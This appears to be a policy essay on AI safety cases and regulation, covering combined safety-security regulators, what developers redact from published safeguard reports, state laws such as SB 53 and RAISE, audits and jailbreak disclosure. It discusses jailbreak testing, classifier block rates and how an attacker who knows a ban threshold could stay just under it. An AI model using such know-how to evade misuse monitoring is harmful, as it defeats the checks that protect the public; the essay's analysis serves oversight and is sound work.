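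The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), written by a taskforce, proposes to go further. It recommends a Commission on Nuclear Regulation as the final decision-maker on all major nuclear regulatory questions, with ONR as the lead regulator in the meantime, and merging the regulator of defence nuclear safety into the system. It mainly argues that overlapping regulators cause cost and delay, but also that complicated systems can make plants harder to maintain. Since ONR already covers civil safety and security, the proposal would matter more for conflicts with environmental, planning and defence regulators, and is weaker evidence for merging the teams that assess accidents and attacks.

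A joint regulator can also neglect one of its jobs. Until 2001 the FAA was responsible for both aviation safety and aviation security. Two months after the September 11 attacks, Congress created the TSA to take over security. An agency with a single purpose cannot treat that purpose as a side issue, but it can ignore problems it causes for others, such as delays or difficult evacuations. Britain combined the two roles in 2014, when the Civil Aviation Authority, its safety regulator, took over aviation security regulation from the transport department, which kept control of policy.

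These examples suggest to me that the strongest case is for one regulator with separate safety and security specialists. The regulator needs enough authority to settle conflicts, and each group of specialists needs enough independence to object. But the cockpit door example shows the limits of any such arrangement, because safety and security regulators who work in the same office can still both assume that the pilot can be trusted.

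### AI bodies that combine the two

For AI, institutions have combined safety and security from an early stage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers both in one chapter, "Safety and Security", which applies to the most capable models. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them.

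The chapter still separates safety measures from security measures. Safety measures concern what the model does and must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and adversarial fine-tuning. Security measures protect the model itself, mainly from theft. Under the code, stopping a customer from getting help with a weapon is therefore a safety measure, even though it means defeating an intelligent opponent. This division resembles the one between Anthropic's deployment and security arguments.

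The code also requires each developer to state which attackers its security should withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The result resembles a design basis threat with some required content, but each developer writes its own. Regulators can compare companies' lists, but a developer competing on speed has a reason to choose attackers it can already stop.

Safety and security can still conflict within a single framework. Outside evaluators can test a model better with extensive access to it, including to versions without safeguards, but security improves when fewer people have such access. The code asks developers to provide for both. A company that writes one framework has to address the conflict in one document, and the AI Office can ask how it decided. If the testing and security teams wrote separate documents, each team could satisfy its own requirements by making the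 other's work harder.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests both whether people can misuse models and whether the models might act against their users' or developers' wishes. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it in February 2025, saying the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

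The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected to leaving out bias. The omission shows how combining safety with security can narrow the agenda. Biased decisions can harm people without an attacker, so they fit easily under "safety" but poorly under "security". The AI Security Institute continued much of its other work under its new name.

Unlike ONR, the institute is not a regulator. It tests models largely by agreement with developers and cannot stop a company from releasing one. It can find within hours that a safeguard fails, as it did with GPT-5.5, but the developer decides what to do about it. A body with both safety and security expertise is more likely to notice a conflict or a gap. A nuclear operator also needs the regulator's approval, which gives it a reason to fix the problem before it starts work.

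## What a published safety case may withhold

A British nuclear operator can keep parts of its security plan from the public because the regulator, ONR, reads them on the public's behalf. No regulator did this for Anthropic's deployment safeguards report of May 2025, which Anthropic published in redacted form while keeping a fuller version inside the company. According to a notice at the front, the internal version has more detail on matters such as proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement".

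A misuse case is hard to publish because it contains much of what an attacker would want to know. To argue that its safeguards cover the most likely routes to a weapon, a developer has to describe those routes. The developer also has to record the weaknesses its red teams found and how much suspicious behaviour leads to a ban. But a safety case is more trustworthy when outsiders have tried to find mistakes in it, and they can't check the parts that are withheld.

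### What a reader of Anthropic's report can check

Anthropic's policy set seven criteria for its safeguards, and an appendix to the report matches each one to evidence.

| What Anthropic had to show | What a reader gets | What a reader can't check |
|---|---|---|
| It has mapped the threats | A summary: non-experts, dozens of questions, weeks or months | The threat models themselves |
| It has several layers of defence | A list of the layers | How often one layer catches what another misses |
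| Red teams rarely get dangerous help | Numbers of attackers, hours and successes | The jailbreaks that worked |
| It repairs weaknesses quickly | One test of retraining, and typical repair times | Whether the repairs to real weaknesses held |
| It monitors the system's performance | A list of what it watches | How large a change would trigger action |
| Exemptions for trusted users are safe | The three things that vetting examines | How many customers are exempt |
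| Partners' platforms meet the same standard | A statement that internal evidence exists | All of that evidence |

The withheld details of the threat models matter most. The policy called for "a compelling case" that Anthropic had mapped the threats sufficiently, but a reader who sees only a summary can judge whether it sounds plausible, not whether Anthropic missed a route to harm.

Readers can do useful work with some of the published numbers, such as the question-by-question scores from the public jailbreak challenge.

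Other numbers lack the detail needed to interpret them. Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, which gave about 10,000 test prompts. Its classifiers blocked 99.7% of them, so about 30 got through. This result is reassuring if those 30 were scattered across many techniques, but if 25 of them came from one technique that worked on every question, Anthropic had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic could have reported which was the case without describing any technique.

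The classifiers also blocked every prompt from an internal trial about planning a biological attack, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 30 prompts is consistent with a miss rate as high as 10%, while a perfect score on 3,000 would put the limit at 0.1%. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public set of stand-in questions about hazardous knowledge. Outsiders could roughly repeat this test, but WMDP deliberately leaves out the most dangerous questions, so the result is less informative about the threat that worries Anthropic.

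### Secrets that a developer can replace

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its complete design. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can replace a key far more easily than a cipher. Security engineers have since applied this principle to defences of all kinds, and it is the best argument for openness about safeguards. Customers who attack a chatbot can probe its safeguards for as long as they have working accounts, so they will work out much of the design anyway. Keeping the design secret therefore mostly hinders honest reviewers.

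A developer can also make secrecy unnecessary by telling its red teams exactly how the safeguards work, as Google DeepMind plans to do. Suppose an informed team needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak and an uninformed one needs 100 (invented figures). If the safety case relies on the 40-hour figure, the developer can publish the design without weakening the case. A case that relied on the 100-hour figure would become wrong if an employee leaked the design.

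Openness also makes it harder for a company to redact a safety case in its own interest. If the company chooses the redactions itself, it can remove a weak argument as easily as a dangerous fact, and readers can't tell which it removed.

However, Kerckhoffs was writing about a system whose secret part is small and easy to replace, unlike a threat model. A ranked list of routes to a biological weapon, with the steps at which novices usually fail, would help somebody who used a rival's model or no model at all, and the developer could not patch the problem after publication. The extra reviewers that publication might attract would not make up for this risk, because few people are qualified to judge such a list and a developer can show it to them privately.

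Detection thresholds fall in between. Suppose a developer bans any account that makes five suspicious requests in a week. An attacker who knows the rule can make four a week and get 40 answers in ten weeks, while one who doesn't may lose his account on the first day. The developer can change the threshold after a leak, but only if it notices the leak, and a stricter threshold will ban more honest customers. It should at least work out how much protection would remain if attackers knew the current rule.

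A developer can therefore publish most of the design, and can publish weaknesses after fixing them, but has good reason to withhold threat models for much longer. Yet outside criticism is most valuable for threat models, because claims about them can rest on expert judgement alone, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. A red team can test a classifier by attacking it, but it can't discover that the experts missed a route to harm unless it can see their list of routes.

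### What developers may legally leave out

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before or when it releases a new model, such a developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also publish its general framework for managing these risks, but it does not have to publish a safety case.

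The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and keep the full text for five years. "Preliminary analyses", one of the examples in Anthropic's 2025 notice, is not on the list. An unfinished analysis can be wrong or embarrassing without being dangerous. (Anthropic wrote its report before the law existed, to meet its own policy.)

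The redaction clause doesn't require the developer to show the full text to anybody. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of risk assessments, usually every three months, but only about risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The summaries don't cover misuse by customers, though the developer must report misuse that causes a serious incident.

Some misuse may not appear in the published summaries. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It covers cyberattacks only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and the attack could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the important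 steps. On a plain reading of the definition, a developer could leave a similar campaign out of its summaries without redacting anything, however much damage it did.

The law gives readers some protection against a dishonest summary. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it has a defence if it acted reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough for the law's main duties to apply. The attorney general would also need a reason to suspect a problem in the withheld text. An employee could provide one, because developers may not stop staff who manage these risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general.

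New York's RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote, has the same redaction clause and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. An office in the state's financial regulator will receive the confidential summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, and the office can add reporting or publication requirements. It could use that power to request the unredacted reasoning about misuse.

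Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to let the European Commission's AI Office see their full safety framework and a report on each covered model. The public gets summaries where these help to assess or reduce the risks, and developers may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California law and the "publicly available summary" of its framework under the EU code, so the AI Office should be able to see more than California does. OpenAI writes that it uses "measurable thresholds" for hacking abilities, but the public version describes the three levels in words, without test scores. OpenAI also writes that it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but gives no figure for those levels.

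For each model, OpenAI records why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. That record is close to a safety case. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reports, but doesn't promise to publish this reasoning in full.

### Government testers

Government institutes have done the most outside checking so far. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, exposing weaknesses that developers could then fix. The institute can also handle dangerous material, such as its own biology test questions, without publishing it.

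The institute's findings are less useful to readers than to developers. In 2025 it compared how long two systems took to break but did not name them, so a reader could not apply the result to any company's safety case. It did name GPT-5.5 in another result, but that result doesn't cover OpenAI's final safeguards. A developer that quotes one of the institute's tests in its safety case should therefore say which version the institute attacked and what changed afterwards.

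Testing a model is also different from reviewing the argument for releasing it. An institute can find a jailbreak without reading the developer's threat models, and a model can pass every test even if its safety case omits an important route to misuse.

### Auditors from 2028

State legislators have tried several times to make developers hire auditors. One draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' record of the bill's versions, *SB 53* (2025). The auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary, which the public could not have requested. Legislators dropped the audits before the bill passed. New York also dropped audits from its own law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A separate New York bill from May 2026 would introduce outside verification,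 but it was still in committee according to the copy published by Smith Moses (2026).

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. From January 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a first among the states. The act also sets rules on what auditors can access and what becomes public, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Much of the requirement's value will depend on those rules, because an auditor who sees only the published framework can't vouch for the withheld parts.

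What an audit reveals will also depend on the question the auditor answers. Latham & Watkins describes a compliance audit, which would check whether a developer did what it promised in its framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits that examine the models' risks and the measures against them. A compliance audit could have caught Anthropic's eleven-month failure to run its classifiers on its feedback platforms, since Anthropic had promised consistent safeguards across its products. It would not show that a threat model was wrong if the developer had followed its own procedure for writing it.

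Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have shared rules about how many invoices to sample and what counts as a serious error, but nobody has settled equivalent rules for deciding whether 3,000 hours of red-teaming is enough. Each developer will also choose and pay its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts, so an auditor who expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

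### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators are employed by another organisation but work inside the developer, so they can observe the system directly as well as read about it.

The eleven-month gap shows why that could matter. Even someone who read Anthropic's full 2025 report would probably not have found it, because a company can't report that a classifier is off if it doesn't know. But someone with access to the traffic records could have compared the classifier's log with the list of platforms.

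Embedding evaluators has drawbacks too. It gives more people access to secrets, and the unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview reportedly began with a worker at a contractor. Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for a year may also come to share their assumptions, and the company could end the arrangement. Its terms will indicate how independent the evaluators are. If they may publish disagreements without the company's approval, they can correct a misleading summary. Otherwise, they can only try to persuade the people who wrote it.

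### Redacting one claim at a time

A developer can also make its redactions easier to judge by attaching each one to a claim. An entry in a published version of the claim tree by Clymer and colleagues might look like this, with invented details:

- **Claim:** the test requests represent what novices would ask.
- **Withheld:** all 200 requests, to protect public safety.
- **Reviewers:** three biologists from a government institute, who read every request in March.
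- **Result:** two agreed with the claim, and one thought the requests neglected a stage of the route.

A published safety case can say that a claim is disputed, and by whom, without telling readers anything useful for building a weapon. Anthropic's 2025 report does something like this for two of its seven criteria, but doesn't name a reviewer or a result. California's requirement that developers describe and justify redactions encourages similar disclosure, though a developer could probably satisfy it with a general sentence.

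The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full document, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. If an attorney general later obtained the document, a matching hash would show that nobody had rewritten it after an incident, though not that the original was accurate.

### Disclosing weaknesses after the repair

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software often tells the maker privately, allows a fixed period for repairs (90 days is common) and then publishes the details. Developers and testers already handle jailbreaks privately while they are being fixed, as OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6. Anthropic's bounty agreement forbids publishing the details, even for jailbreaks the company has fixed.

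Anthropic has a reason for that rule, since a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another's models. In the 2026 prompt injection competition, attacks that had beaten the best-defended model often worked on the others too. If jailbreaks transfer in the same way, publishing one after a single company has blocked it could expose the models of companies that hadn't heard about it. To avoid this, whoever finds a jailbreak would have to tell every affected developer and wait until they had all blocked it, or publish without the method.

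A developer can withhold the method behind a jailbreak and still publish much of the useful information about it. For each reported jailbreak, the developer could give the date of the report, the date of the repair, the number of test questions the attack worked on, and whether the same attack succeeded again later. Nobody could repeat an attack from those four facts, but readers could use them to check Anthropic's statement that ordinary repairs often take 1 to 10 days.
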